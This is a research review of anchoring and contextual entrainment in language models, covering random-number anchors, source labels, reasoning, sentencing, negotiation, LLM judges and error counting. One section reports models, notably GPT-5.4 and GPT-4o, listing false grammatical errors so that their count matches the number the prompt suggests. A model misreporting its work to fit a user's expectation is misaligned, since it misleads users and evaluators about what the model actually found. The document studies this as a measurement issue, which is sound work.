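Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found independent evidence for a general form of copying, which they call contextual entrainment. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, they gave five models factual questions, sometimes after an unrelated statement or a single random word. One prompt was the word "Promotion" followed by a question about the colour of the inside of a mango. Putting a word in the prompt made the models more likely to give it as the answer, even when it made no sense as one.

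Entrainment differs from language models' better-known tendency to continue a repeated sequence. A model that has read "node struction" may write "struction" after the next "node". Entrainment can occur without the repeated "node", as long as "struction" has appeared before.

The researchers found that distracting words typically began with a probability between 0.00001 and 0.001, which the context could raise 10 to 100 times. "Promotion" would still be a very unlikely answer. But when the question asks for a number, an irrelevant number in the prompt may already be a plausible answer. If 79 has a probability of 0.1 as Gandhi's age at death and its odds increase tenfold, the probability becomes about 0.53. Entrainment alone could therefore produce a large anchoring effect.

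Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, extended this work from words to whole sentences and tested 26 models. They measured entrainment as the rise in a sentence's average log-probability per token when the same sentence appears earlier in the prompt. Among the Qwen3 models, entrainment fell from 3.91 in the smallest (0.6 billion parameters) to 3.35 in the largest (32 billion), or from roughly a 50-fold to a 28-fold increase in the probability of each token. Larger models in the other families also showed less entrainment. The exception was false statements about the subject of the question, for which entrainment rose slightly with size.

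However, the context's effect on sentences it did not contain grew with model size. For an opinion that answered the new question and took the same side as the opinion in the prompt, the rise was 0.06 in the smallest Qwen3 model and 0.27 in the largest. Liu and Chu suggest that smaller models rely more on repeating tokens, and larger ones more on broader features such as topic and style.

If numbers behave the same way, anchoring in larger models might involve less copying and more of a shift towards nearby values. But the experiments used facts and opinions, and a related opinion is at best a loose analogy for a nearby number. A slot-machine result is also more like a random word than a relevant statement, and the trend with size may be reversed for random words. *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) reports that a random word's logit rose by 0.82 in a model with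 111 million parameters and by 1.97 in one with 13 billion, although both are from the older Cerebras-GPT family.

### How to tell the two apart

The simplest test is to leave the anchor out of the options. The slot machine would still stop on 49, but the options might be 15, 21, 27, 38 and 45. If the anchor only makes an exact match more likely, it should now have no effect. If it shifts the estimate, 38 and 45 should become more likely relative to 15 and 21. Researchers could also reanalyse the existing results by discarding the anchor option, rescaling the other eight probabilities to add up to 1 and using them to calculate a weighted average of the remaining options, as in the last row of the invented example.

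To find out which effect the circuits carry, researchers would need to repeat the search with a different measure. They could adapt one that Hanna and colleagues used for another task. Hanna and colleagues gave GPT-2 unfinished sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", added up the probabilities of all endings above 41, and subtracted those of all other endings. A similar measure for anchoring could compare the options above the correct answer with those below it, leaving out the anchor. If this produced much the same circuit as m does, the circuit would be carrying more than a preference for one option.

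Questions without answer options need more care, because some models write a number one digit at a time. After an anchor of 49, such a model might become more likely to start its answer with a 4 simply by copying the first digit. Every number from 40 to 49 would then become more probable, which would look like a magnitude shift. Comparing the change in probability for 41 and 50 would distinguish the two explanations. A magnitude shift should raise the probability of 50 more, because 50 is much closer to 49, while copying the first digit would raise only the probability of 41.

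In *When Every Choice Is Correct*, Huang and Liu (2026) asked models to pick a number from 1 to 30. They scored each number by the probability that the model would write its digits followed by something other than a digit, so that 1 got no credit for the start of 17. In one experiment, they increased the activity of a single unit in Qwen3-4B just before the answer, and the model's choice changed from 17 to 15. Both answers start with 1, so looking only at the first digit would have missed the change. Their prompts contained no anchor, but comparing these scores with and without a slot-machine number in the prompt would show whether numbers near it also become more likely.

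Another test would spell out the anchor as "forty-nine". This should weaken copying of the token "49" but leave a magnitude shift largely intact. Models have components that could support such a shift. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) audited 17 models and found units in every one that respond most to a particular number and less to numbers further from it. In the Llama, Phi and Mistral models, many of these units responded similarly to digits and to spelled-out numbers. But the paper warns that a model doesn't necessarily use all the information researchers can read from it.

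Switching off the attention heads behind entrainment would test more directly whether anchoring is mostly copying. Liu and Chu found that switching off a shared set of 2–4% of a model's heads cut entrainment by almost half, from 2.02 to 1.11 on average, while switching off the same number of random heads made almost no difference. Researchers could switch off the shared set and repeat the slot-machine questions to see whether anchoring weakens too. They could start with the base and tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, where researchers have already found both entrainment heads and anchoring circuits.

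### Fewer options, different effects

A published check by Owusu and colleagues poses a problem for both accounts. They varied the number of options from two to nine and counted the questions on which a low anchor lowered the expected value and a high anchor raised it. If the two directions were random and independent, about 25% of questions would meet both conditions.

| Model | 2 options | 3 options | 5 options | 9 options |
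|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87% | 86% | 76% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 38% | 40% | 42% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27% | 55% | 80% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% | 12% | 40% | 66% |

Only base Llama showed the effect consistently with two or three options. With two options, base Qwen was close to chance. Tuned Qwen was far below chance, which means its answers usually failed to follow the anchor in at least one direction. On average, its expected value moved away from the anchor in both directions, rising by 0.105 of the answer range after a low anchor and falling by 0.421 after a high one.

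The options always spanned the range between the two anchors, so a list of two presumably contained only the anchors. In that case, a fall of 0.421 means a slot machine showing the higher number made the model 42 percentage points less likely to choose that number. Copying should be easiest with such a short list, and a magnitude shift should also favour the higher option, so neither explains the result. The tuned model may have treated the repeated number as a trick and avoided it, but nobody has tested this.

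The team used nine options because the expected pattern was more reliable with longer lists. That is reasonable for a study of how anchoring works, but the circuits were found in only one format, and the model's response to the same sentence can reverse in another format. Repeating the circuit search with two options would show whether the tuned Qwen's answer shifts away from the number through the same edges that otherwise shift it towards the number.

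## The same number called random or reliable

The sentence "The slot machine stopped on 49" gives a model both a number and its source. A careful reader would use the source to decide whether the number matters, and would treat 49 differently if it came from a reference book. To test whether models do the same, Jhang kept the number and changed only the description of its source, in an experiment whose plan was public before the main data collection began. The results come from a single-author preprint (November 2026), so they still need independent replication.

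### One number, two sources

The experiment has 50 factual questions, 30 from SynAnchors and 20 that Jhang wrote. Each has a high anchor, the true value times 1.5, and a low anchor, the true value divided by 1.5. If the answer is 100, the anchors are 150 and about 67. In one version of the prompt, the anchor is described as the output of an unrelated random-number generator, and the model is told to consider whether the true value is higher or lower. In another, the same number is attributed to a "reliable reference source", and there is also a version with no anchor.

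Jhang calculated the numbers labelled random from the true values, and a model that repeated them would be wrong by at most 50%. But the prompt doesn't include this information, so the numbers are irrelevant based on the prompt alone.

Jhang tested six configurations: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode off, and Gemini 3.8 Flash at a low and a high reasoning setting. Jhang asked every version of every question in a fresh conversation.

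### An index based on ratios

The 50 answers differ enormously in size, so Jhang used logarithms in the anchoring index:

log anchoring index = [ln(estimate after high anchor) − ln(estimate after low anchor)] / [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)]

The high anchor is always 2.25 times the low one, so the denominator is ln 2.25, or about 0.81. If a model answers 105 after the high anchor and 95 after the low one, the numerator is ln(105/95), or about 0.10, and the index is about 0.12. An index of 1 means the estimates differ by the same factor as the anchors.

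The two indices diverge when a model is far from the truth. A model that overestimates everything tenfold might answer 1,050 and 950 when the true value is 100. The ordinary index would be 100/83, or 1.2, which looks like more than full adoption of the anchor. The logarithmic index would still be 0.12, because the estimates differ by about 10%.

Source selectivity is the index for the reliable label minus the index for the random label. If a model's estimate moves halfway to a number labeled reliable but doesn't move when the same number is labeled random, its selectivity is 0.5.

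### How selective should a model be?

The ideal selectivity depends on what the model already knows. On a logarithmic scale, someone who combines their own guess with a reliable figure should move towards the figure by the fraction

w = (uncertainty of guess)² / [(uncertainty of guess)² + (uncertainty of source)²]

where each uncertainty is a standard deviation in logarithms. The index for such a person is exactly w, because their own guess is the same after both anchors and cancels out. If the guess could easily be wrong by a factor of 2 and the source by 10%, w is about 0.98. If they know the answer to within 1%, w is about 0.01. A random number deserves no weight in either case, so the ideal selectivity is also 0.98 for the first person and 0.01 for the second.

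A selectivity near zero can therefore mean opposite things, as these invented cases show.

| | Index, random label | Index, reliable label | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the answers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsure, uses the label | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Unsure, follows any number | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |

Jhang also notes that the "reliable" numbers are all wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a model that can answer correctly without them may reasonably ignore them. Selectivity therefore measures how much a model takes a number's source into account, rather than how accurate its estimates are.

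### What the random numbers did

The effect of the two labels varied by model. At one extreme, Qwen3-8B had an average index of about 0.946 for numbers that the prompt called random. For a true value of 100, that corresponds to estimates of roughly 147 and 68 after anchors of 150 and 67. No model in SynAnchors averaged more than 0.618 on the comparative questions, where the prompts did not describe the anchor as random. The "random" label did not stop Qwen3-8B from following the numbers almost completely, which left it little room to follow numbers called reliable more closely.

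At the other extreme, gpt-oss-120b had an index of 0.039, equivalent to estimates of about 102 and 98. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also had small average indices. Tests that Jhang had planned in advance found no significant effect of random numbers on the estimates of Sonnet or gpt-oss-120b, but they don't rule out a small shift. If a model's answers to a repeated question vary by about 10%, the index for one question has a standard error of around 0.17 even without anchoring. Averaging over 50 questions reduces the standard error to about 0.025, or to around 0.12 if the model's answers vary by 50%.

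The scores were likely low partly because the models could already answer some of the questions. On a separate set of ten questions, GPT-6.1 Sol and both settings of Gemini could answer too many, so Jhang followed rules set in advance and treated their anchoring results as purely descriptive. Huang and colleagues chose the SynAnchors questions because they were unfamiliar to the models of early 2025, but newer models may have broader knowledge and may also have been trained on online copies of these questions.

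In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, gpt-oss-120b had a median index of at least 0.90 on invented quantities, compared with 0.039 on Jhang's factual questions. Calling the model resistant or susceptible is therefore misleading without saying what it was asked. The same caution applies to Qwen3-8B, which may have followed the random numbers because it had no usable answer of its own.

Borjigin and colleagues presented the AnchorBench benchmark at the 2026 Conference on Language Modeling. According to Jhang, it similarly separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones and tests them across several prompt pathways.

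In another experiment in the same preprint, Jhang used no numerical anchors and found a clearer response to sources. Models judged which of two options was better for a person in 32 everyday decisions. Some prompts described one option as the status quo or the preselected default and stated that this was a random assignment. In others, an independent adviser who had reviewed the person's circumstances recommended one option. The advice shifted the probabilities by at least five percentage points in all six configurations. The random labels had small average effects in several configurations, but the formal tests found no reliable effect. So current models can give weight to an informed recommendation and largely disregard a random label, at least when the prompt is explicit about the source. This comparison is looser than the one with anchors, though, because a recommendation differs from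 a default in more than its source.

### Asking for five estimates

People sometimes improve a guess by making a second one and averaging the two. Jhang adapted this idea by asking a model for five estimates in one reply, each with a weight between 0 and 1, and taking the weighted average.

This had opposite effects on two of the models. Qwen3-8B's index for random numbers fell from 0.946 to 0.338, while gpt-oss-120b's rose from 0.039 to 0.197. The formal test found no significant change in Claude Sonnet 5.5.

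Averaging could explain both changes. A model that strongly favours 100 will answer 100 when it can give only one number. When it must give five, it needs alternatives, and the number in the prompt is an obvious candidate. If it gives the anchor a weight of 0.2 and 100 the remaining 0.8, the averages are 110 with the high anchor and 93 with the low one, and the index is 0.20, almost exactly what gpt-oss-120b scored. A model that would otherwise repeat the anchor has to put some of its weight elsewhere, which lowers its index. The format would then move both kinds of model towards the middle of the index without making either better at judging relevance. Jhang did not test this explanation and regards the internal causes as open.

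Changing the answer scale looked more promising in a pilot with GPT-4o-mini. Irrelevant high and low anchors produced averages 3.27 percentage points apart when the model gave five estimates from 0 to 100, but only 0.87 points apart when it answered from 0 to 13 and Jhang converted the results. The pilot had only four problems in each condition. In a larger test on probability puzzles, four other models repeated a percentage from the puzzle in 31% of replies on the 0–100 scale and in under 1% on the 0–13 scale, but their average error was 6.8 points higher on the 0–13 scale. The percentages in the puzzles were relevant, so this test doesn't measure anchoring, but it shows that a model can stop repeating a number without estimating any better.

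### Telling a model to ignore the number

A shift in the model's answer is harder to defend when the prompt tells it to ignore the number than when the prompt only labels the number's source, because a label leaves open whether the number is relevant.

Lou and Sun tried such an instruction in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024). They gave 12 questions to GPT-4 and GPT-4o, along with hints in the form of expert predictions. They compared several remedies, including chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason step by step before it answers, and separate instructions to ignore the hint, start from general principles or reflect on its answer. Anchoring persisted in the stronger GPT models despite both chain-of-thought and the instruction to ignore the hint.

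An expert's prediction is relevant information. Using it would be sensible if the user had not asked the model to disregard it, so step-by-step reasoning might well lead a model to keep it. The failure of the "ignore" instruction is stronger evidence of a problem, because the model kept using information that the user had ruled out. However, both models are now old, and there were only 12 questions.

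Lou and Sun also tested prompts that contain both the high and the low hint. This remedy balances the information instead of asking the model to discount it. It also makes the usual comparison less informative. Because every prompt contains both numbers, answers can't differ by which hint was given, even if the model still relies heavily on their average.

Jhang tested a similar instruction on newer models in an experiment on hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it is known. Models first rated the probability of each of two outcomes in 90 short situations. In separate conversations, Jhang told them that one outcome had happened and asked them to set it aside and reconstruct a prediction from "the situation alone". On average, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash at both settings rated that outcome as less likely than they had without knowing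 it had happened, the opposite of the human bias.

The instruction accounted for some of this. Without it, the ratings were 3.93 percentage points higher in Sonnet and 0.85 points higher in Gemini at the high setting. But Gemini's ratings at that setting were almost 4 points too low with the instruction, so most of that shortfall must have another cause. Jhang suggests that the models may have seen these public test items before, or that the wording of the reconstruction question had its own effect.

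Telling a model to ignore something can therefore have too little effect or too much. A user who knows which number to remove can avoid both problems by deleting it and asking again in a new conversation.

### More reasoning, requested and actual

In tests of the seven models on the five managerial decisions described earlier, Kraishan found that longer reasoning did not reliably reduce the anchor's effect. If anchoring came from a hasty first impression, models should have overcome it by reasoning for longer.

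The items come from a larger benchmark by Malberg and colleagues, *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024). In the control prompt, the model estimates a variable on an 11-point percentage scale. The anchored prompt first asks it to compare the variable with a given number. Kraishan collected ten answers to each prompt and scored the shift as

s = k × (average option with anchor − average option without) / (number of options − 1)

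where k is 1 or −1, whichever makes a shift in the direction expected of people positive. If the average rises from option 5.0 to option 6.6, s is 1.6/10, or 0.16. That was about the average across the models (0.163, with a 95% interval from 0.111 to 0.215).

Kraishan requested limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens to vary how much the models reasoned. The amount they actually reasoned often bore little relation to these limits.

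| Requested limit | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

The table gives average reasoning tokens per call. The service Kraishan used converted the limits for GPT-5.1 into a single level of effort. Reasoning could not be switched off in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, and they exceeded the 1,024-token limit in 79% and 52% of calls, respectively. Kraishan therefore sensibly analysed the tokens the models actually used, but only Claude Haiku 4.5 went from no reasoning to several hundred tokens in more than one step.

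Most of the statistical tests also combined anchoring with five other biases, such as framing and loss aversion. Reasoning models shifted slightly more than their non-reasoning counterparts (a difference of 0.031), but the 95% interval included zero (−0.010 to 0.074). Only five of the 30 items in that comparison tested anchoring. A separate test on those five also found no reliable trend with reasoning length.

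The instruction to restate every number in the prompt removed only about a tenth of the average shift, equivalent to three answers in every 20 moving by one option on an 11-point scale. The shift shrank in five of the seven models, but grew in DeepSeek-V3. It also shrank on all five items, but five items are too few to establish the effect, even when the direction is the same for all of them. If increases and decreases were equally likely, the chance of all five changes going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.0625, which is above the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

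Restating the anchor puts it into the text a second time, closer to the answer. This should have strengthened the anchoring effect if models were anchored mainly because they tend to repeat words from their context. Perhaps restating a number makes a model more likely to take its role into account, but Kraishan did not test that.

### Why other studies favour reasoning models

Reasoning models were among the least anchored in SynAnchors. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (Takenami, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied anchoring in simulated price negotiations, and according to Jhang, reasoning models were less affected there too. Several differences between the studies could explain why these findings appear to conflict with Kraishan's.

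Comparisons between separate models can't isolate the effect of reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, for example, differ in training data, size and knowledge as well as in whether they reason at length. Kraishan made a cleaner comparison by switching reasoning on and off within Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, and found no benefit across the six biases. In Kraishan's results, the thinking version of Qwen3 had the smallest average shift, 0.11, and the version of Claude Haiku 4.5 that didn't reason had the largest, 0.20. Comparing only those two could misleadingly suggest that reasoning nearly halves anchoring.

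The questions also differ in how much reasoning can help. Reasoning can help a model recall a fact or work out an estimate from other facts, and either would give it an alternative to the anchor. Jhang's probability puzzles have exact solutions, and asking four models to work through the arithmetic cut their average error from 5.05 to 0.76 percentage points. Managerial judgements can't be calculated this way, so a model can produce several hundred tokens about a company's prospects and still have no better figure than the one in the prompt.

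The two studies also score the effect differently. The relative error in SynAnchors can fall just because a model's answers become steadier. Kraishan's score compares averages, so random variation largely cancels out, but it doesn't account for the distance to the anchor. A shift of 16 percentage points is 80% of the way to an anchor 20 points away, but 27% of the way to one 60 points away. Putting the two studies' scores on a common scale would require those distances.

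Finally, the effect of good reasoning should depend on the anchor's source. It should lead a model to dismiss the output of a random-number generator, but it may justify relying on an expert's forecast, as in Lou and Sun's questions. The anchors in Kraishan's items fall in between, since a number in a business scenario could be a hint or arbitrary. If reasoning improves judgement about sources, it should raise source selectivity, even if the average pull of all anchors stays the same. Jhang's two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash could have tested this prediction, but the model could already answer too many of the questions.

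## Sentences, prices and grades after a stray number

Most of the questions so far had factual answers, so researchers could compare a shifted estimate with the truth. A prison sentence, a price or a grade has no single correct value, but researchers can still present the same case twice, change only an irrelevant number, and see whether the decision changes.

### Dice before a prison sentence

Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006), in *Playing dice with criminal sentences*, gave legal professionals a fictitious case about a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. Englich (2006) describes the procedure in *Blind or Biased?*. Junior lawyers read the case and the relevant law, then threw dice that the researchers had loaded to give a total of 3 or 9. The lawyers wrote the total on their questionnaire as the prosecutor's demand in months, judged whether it was too low,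 too high or just right, and then chose a sentence as if they were the judge.

*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) reports mean sentences of 5.28 months after a throw of 3 and 7.81 months after a 9. If the dice had not affected the lawyers, the two means should have been roughly equal, even though individual sentences ranged from one month to 12 months on probation. Dividing the 2.53-month difference by the 6-point difference between the throws gives an anchoring index of about 0.42. Yet 79% of the participants said that the number was not relevant to their decision.

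Another of the experiments tested more experienced professionals, judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience. They too gave higher sentences after reading a demand for nine months than after reading one for three, even though they were clearly told the number was random.

These experiments used the comparative procedure, which produces anchoring far more reliably than exposure to a number alone. Labeling the number a prosecutor's demand may also have mattered. Judges normally give such demands a lot of weight, and they could do so out of habit even when they know that this one came from dice.

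Englich, Mussweiler and Strack attributed the effect to selective recall, because incriminating arguments came to mind more easily after a high number than after a low one. Harris and colleagues later failed to reproduce a key result of that theory, which counts against the explanation but not against the difference in sentences. It is unclear how large the effect would be in a real trial, where the judge hears many numbers. Palo Alto University's *anchoring effects might have undesirable consequences* quotes a synthesis of legal studies in which the presence of several salient numbers seemed to limit anchoring.

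### The same crime for a decision model

Imperatrice and colleagues adapted the dice experiment for Jev, a TypeSafe AI model that gives structured judgements instead of writing text. A developer sends Jev a description of a situation and a question with a fixed set of answers, and Jev returns a probability for each answer. Other software can act on these probabilities directly. TypeSafe calls Jev a "System One" model, after the psychological term for fast, intuitive thinking.

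Every prompt contained the same shoplifting case, preceded by a sentence that gave the sum of two dice. The team collected 500 responses for each sum from 2 to 12. The prompts didn't link the dice to a prosecutor or include a comparison question, so this was a test of mere exposure, and the dice gave Jev no reason to change its probabilities.

Jev rated the appropriate sentence on an ordered scale from 3 to 9 months. For questions of this type, Jev numbers the levels from 0 upwards and returns the probability-weighted average of those numbers as a score.

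The team converted this score into months. Suppose the levels are one month apart, so that level 0 means 3 months, and Jev gives probabilities of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2 to sentences of 5, 6, 7 and 8 months. The score is 0.2 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 5 = 3.5, which corresponds to 6.5 months. This figure is an average weighted by Jev's probabilities, not a sentence Jev chose, and it falls between two of the levels.

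The table compares the mean for Jev with the mean for the junior lawyers at the two sums that both experiments used.

| | Mean after 3 | Mean after 9 | Difference | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior lawyers | 5.28 months | 7.81 months | 2.53 months | 0.42 |
| Jev | 6.248 months | 6.550 months | 0.302 months | 0.05 |

For Jev, the difference is about nine days. Over the full range, the mean rose from 6.338 months after a sum of 2 to 6.811 after a sum of 12, a difference of about two weeks. But it fell between sums of 2 and 4, and generally rose from 5 onwards.

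Copying could explain part of this shape. The scale has no 2-month level, so a sum of 2 has nothing to match, while a sum of 3 or 4 matches a level near the bottom, and copying it would pull the mean down. If Jev began with equal probabilities for seven levels, the matching level would need only about 37% more weight than each of the others to produce the difference between 3 and 9. However, copying should make the mean lowest at 3, and it was lower at 4. Copying also can't explain why the mean was higher after 12 than after 9, since the scale has no 12-month level either. A general sense that the number is large seems a more likely explanation at the upper end.

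The case gave Jev little information. Its confidence in these answers averaged at most 17.6% and fell to 0.8% when the dice summed to 12. A value near 0 means the probabilities are about as widely spread as if every level were equally likely. Owusu and Feldman's results suggest that a model this unsure should be easy to influence, but the dice changed the mean sentence by less than half a month.

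The table doesn't show that Jev would resist anchors better than lawyers under the same conditions, because the lawyers compared the number with their own view of the case and could choose sentences outside the range of 3 to 9 months. The 95% interval for Jev's nine-day difference is narrow (0.287 to 0.318 months) because the team repeated one prompt. A different crime or scale might produce a larger or smaller shift. The team didn't test a prompt without dice, so it isn't clear which sums raised the sentence and which lowered it.

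### A high opening price

Unlike a dice roll, a seller's opening price can be informative, because it may show how much the seller hopes to get. Sellers often start high, so a sensible buyer treats the price as weak evidence and doesn't let it change what the item is worth to them. Takenami and colleagues tested how language models respond to an opening price by having one model sell an item to another.

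The experiment used 161 items and their target prices from a collection of bargaining dialogues, with two negotiations per item in each of three conditions. In the baseline, neither side received instructions about anchoring. In the second condition, the seller received instructions to use the anchoring effect by opening above its target price. In the third, the buyer also received a warning about this tactic and advice to focus on its own target, make a low counter-offer and ask the seller to justify the price.

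The objective measure is utility, which shows how good the agreed price is for one side. For the buyer, the formula is

utility = (maximum price − agreed price) / (maximum price − target price)

A utility of 1 means that the buyer paid its target price, and a negative utility means that it paid more than its maximum. For scoring, the team set this maximum, which the models never saw, at 70% of the way from the buyer's target to the seller's. In one pair of negotiations over an apartment, the targets were $1,530 and $2,550, so the buyer's maximum was $2,244. The buyer agreed to $2,150 in the baseline and $2,450 in the anchoring condition, so its utility fell from 0.13 to −0.29. Takenami and colleagues call this loss of 0.42 the buyer's susceptibility.

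The table shows the average results for two standard models and two reasoning models as buyers. GPT-4o was the seller for the standard models, and Qwen2.5 was the seller for the reasoning models.

| Buyer | Baseline utility | Loss without a warning | Loss with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| QwQ (reasoning) | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.00 |

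A loss of 0.38 means the price rose by about 27% of the gap between the two targets. Takenami and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are less prone to anchoring, but without a warning o1 lost slightly more than GPT-4o. QwQ did better than Qwen2.5 in both conditions, and this comparison is more informative because QwQ is based on Qwen2.5. With a warning, both reasoning models lost less than their counterparts. They may have been better at resisting the opening price, or at following the negotiating advice that came with the warning.

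The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the opening price. The seller was told to use anchoring to gain an advantage, which may have made it bargain harder throughout. In the apartment example, the baseline seller opened at $2,550 and then offered $2,300 and $2,150. The anchoring seller opened at $2,750 and then offered $2,650 and $2,450. The final price rose by $300 but the opening price by only $200, so the smaller total concessions must account for at least some of the difference. A cleaner test would keep the seller's later offers the same and change only the first.

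After each negotiation, the models also rated their satisfaction from 1 to 7 in a 16-question survey. As a buyer, GPT-4o gave the process an average rating of 5.42 in the anchoring condition, up from 5.30 in the baseline, even though it paid more. Takenami and colleagues suggest that a large discount from a high opening price looks like a success. Someone who used these ratings to judge the buyer's deal would have missed the loss.

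### An earlier grade

Developers often use one language model to grade the work of another. If the work fails, a model revises it and the judge grades it again, sometimes with the earlier grade still in the prompt. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested how that earlier grade affects the new one. Eight models graded 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, and the team counted a text as accepted if it scored at least 4.0.

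In the baseline, the judge's prompt contained only the task, the text and the grading criteria. The anchored condition used the same texts, but the prompt also described each one as a revision and gave an attempt number and a prior score. The researchers drew this score at random from 0 to just under 4, so it was unrelated to the quality of the text, but nothing in the prompt indicated that.

| Judge | Change in average grade | Change in acceptance rate (percentage points) |
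|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −22.29 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −14.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −4.40 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −3.06 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −8.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −5.74 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | +0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | +4.19 |

The average grade fell reliably in every model except Llama-3.1-8B, although the fall in Llama-3.3-70B was tiny. Grades for code reviews fell much less than grades for summaries, factual answers and creative writing.

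Whether a judge should use an earlier score depends on its task. If the score is genuine and the judge is unsure, a low score for a previous draft is some evidence that the new draft is also weak. But developers usually want the second grade to be independent, in which case the judge should ignore the first. Otherwise, anyone who combines the two grades will count the first one twice. Suppose a text gets a 2 from the first judge and would get a 4 from the second judge alone, for an average of 3. If the second judge sees the 2 and lowers its grade to 3.6, the average falls to 2.8 without any new evidence about the text.

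It's less clear that the size of the number caused the grades to fall. In a closer test on one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 gave average grades of 5.00 in the baseline, 4.80 when the prompt described the text as a revision, and 4.36 when it also included the attempt number and prior score. Yet the probability that the grade would begin with a 4 was almost the same whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9. If the prior score had acted as an anchor, the grade should have been lower after a 1.0. GPT-4.1 may have lowered its grades because an earlier version had failed, whatever its exact score.

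In a test on one summary, each extra point in the prior score raised GPT-4.1's new grade by about 0.27, an anchoring index of 0.27. A warning to disregard the earlier score and other revision details reduced this to almost exactly 0. But the overall drop from the baseline was 0.457 with the warning and 0.429 without it. The warning seems to have stopped the model from following the particular number, but not from marking down a text that had failed before. Asking the model to analyse each criterion before grading increased both effects, to an index of about 0.51 and a drop of 0.633.

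All the prior scores were below the pass mark, so the experiment doesn't show whether a high score would raise grades. The anchored prompt also differed from the baseline in more than the number. Kapetanovic and colleagues acknowledge that separating these effects would require a matching prompt with an irrelevant number in place of the score.

### A suggested number of errors

A model can also treat a number in the prompt as a target. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, asked six models to list the grammatical errors in 123 short passages by learners of English. One human annotator had found between three and seven errors in each passage. Some prompts gave no error count. Others gave the annotator's count, or a count two higher or two lower.

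A user who states an exact number of errors may have a good reason for it, so a proofreader who finds fewer might reread the passage, but should then list only the errors that are there, even if the total differs from the user's. For one passage with four annotated errors, GPT-4o reported only one when the prompt suggested no number, correctly changing "theirselves" to "themselves". When the prompt stated that there were six, it repeated that correction and added five false ones, including four about spaces that weren't in the text.

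Yang measured how far a suggestion changed the reported count with a sensitivity index:

sensitivity index = |errors reported with the suggestion − errors reported without it| / annotated number of errors

The index is calculated for each passage and then averaged. When the prompt suggested two errors too few, the index was 1.928 for GPT-5.4 and 0.751 for GPT-4o. The table shows why it is misleading to conclude from these figures that GPT-5.4 is more than twice as suggestible.

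| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average miscount, no suggestion | +1.24 | +7.27 |
| Average miscount, two too few suggested | −1.74 | −1.29 |
| Average miscount, two too many suggested | +2.00 | +2.00 |
| Sensitivity index, two too few suggested | 0.751 | 1.928 |
| Anchoring index, high against low suggestion | 0.94 | 0.82 |

Without a suggestion, GPT-5.4 reported about seven more errors than the annotator had marked. It therefore had much further to fall when the prompt suggested a low number. For a passage with four errors, these averages mean a drop from about 11.3 to 2.7 for GPT-5.4, and from 5.2 to 2.3 for GPT-4o. Dividing by four gives about 2.1 and 0.75. The false suggestion actually brought GPT-5.4's count closer to the annotator's. (Some of the extra errors may also have been real ones that the annotator missed.)

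The anchoring index avoids this problem because it compares the two suggestions with each other. The suggestions always differ by four errors, and the reported counts differed by an average of 3.740 for GPT-4o and 3.285 for GPT-5.4. By this measure, both models followed the suggested number closely, GPT-5.4 slightly less so. The study's two Claude models behaved similarly. Its two Gemini models moved by only 0.21 and 0.14 errors, but they reported too few errors in every condition.

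These large shifts may come more from instruction-following than from anchoring. The number was presented as a fact in the prompt, along with an instruction to find all the errors, and GPT-5.4 reported exactly the suggested total every time the suggestion was too high. Yang makes no claim about the cause and focuses on how a prompt containing the right number can make a model look better at proofreading than it is. When the prompt included the annotated number of errors, GPT-5.4's score for matching the count rose from 0.582 to 0.988 out of 1, while its score for finding the right errors stayed at about 0.20.

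Developers sometimes include such hints in prompts for other reasons. Yang cites a 2024 competition on correcting medical notes, in which each note contained either one error or none. The organisers included this limit in the prompt for their GPT-4 baseline. This may help a model do the task, but a count that matches the expected one is then weaker evidence that the model can find errors.

### When a small shift changes a decision

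A stray number changes a yes-or-no decision only if it moves the score across the threshold. GPT-4.1's average grades for the summary, where the pass mark is 4.0, show how much this depends on the starting score.

| Prompt | Without prior score | With prior score | Change | Decision based on the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.245 | 3.817 | −0.429 | Pass becomes fail |
| With warning | 4.500 | 4.043 | −0.457 | Pass both times |

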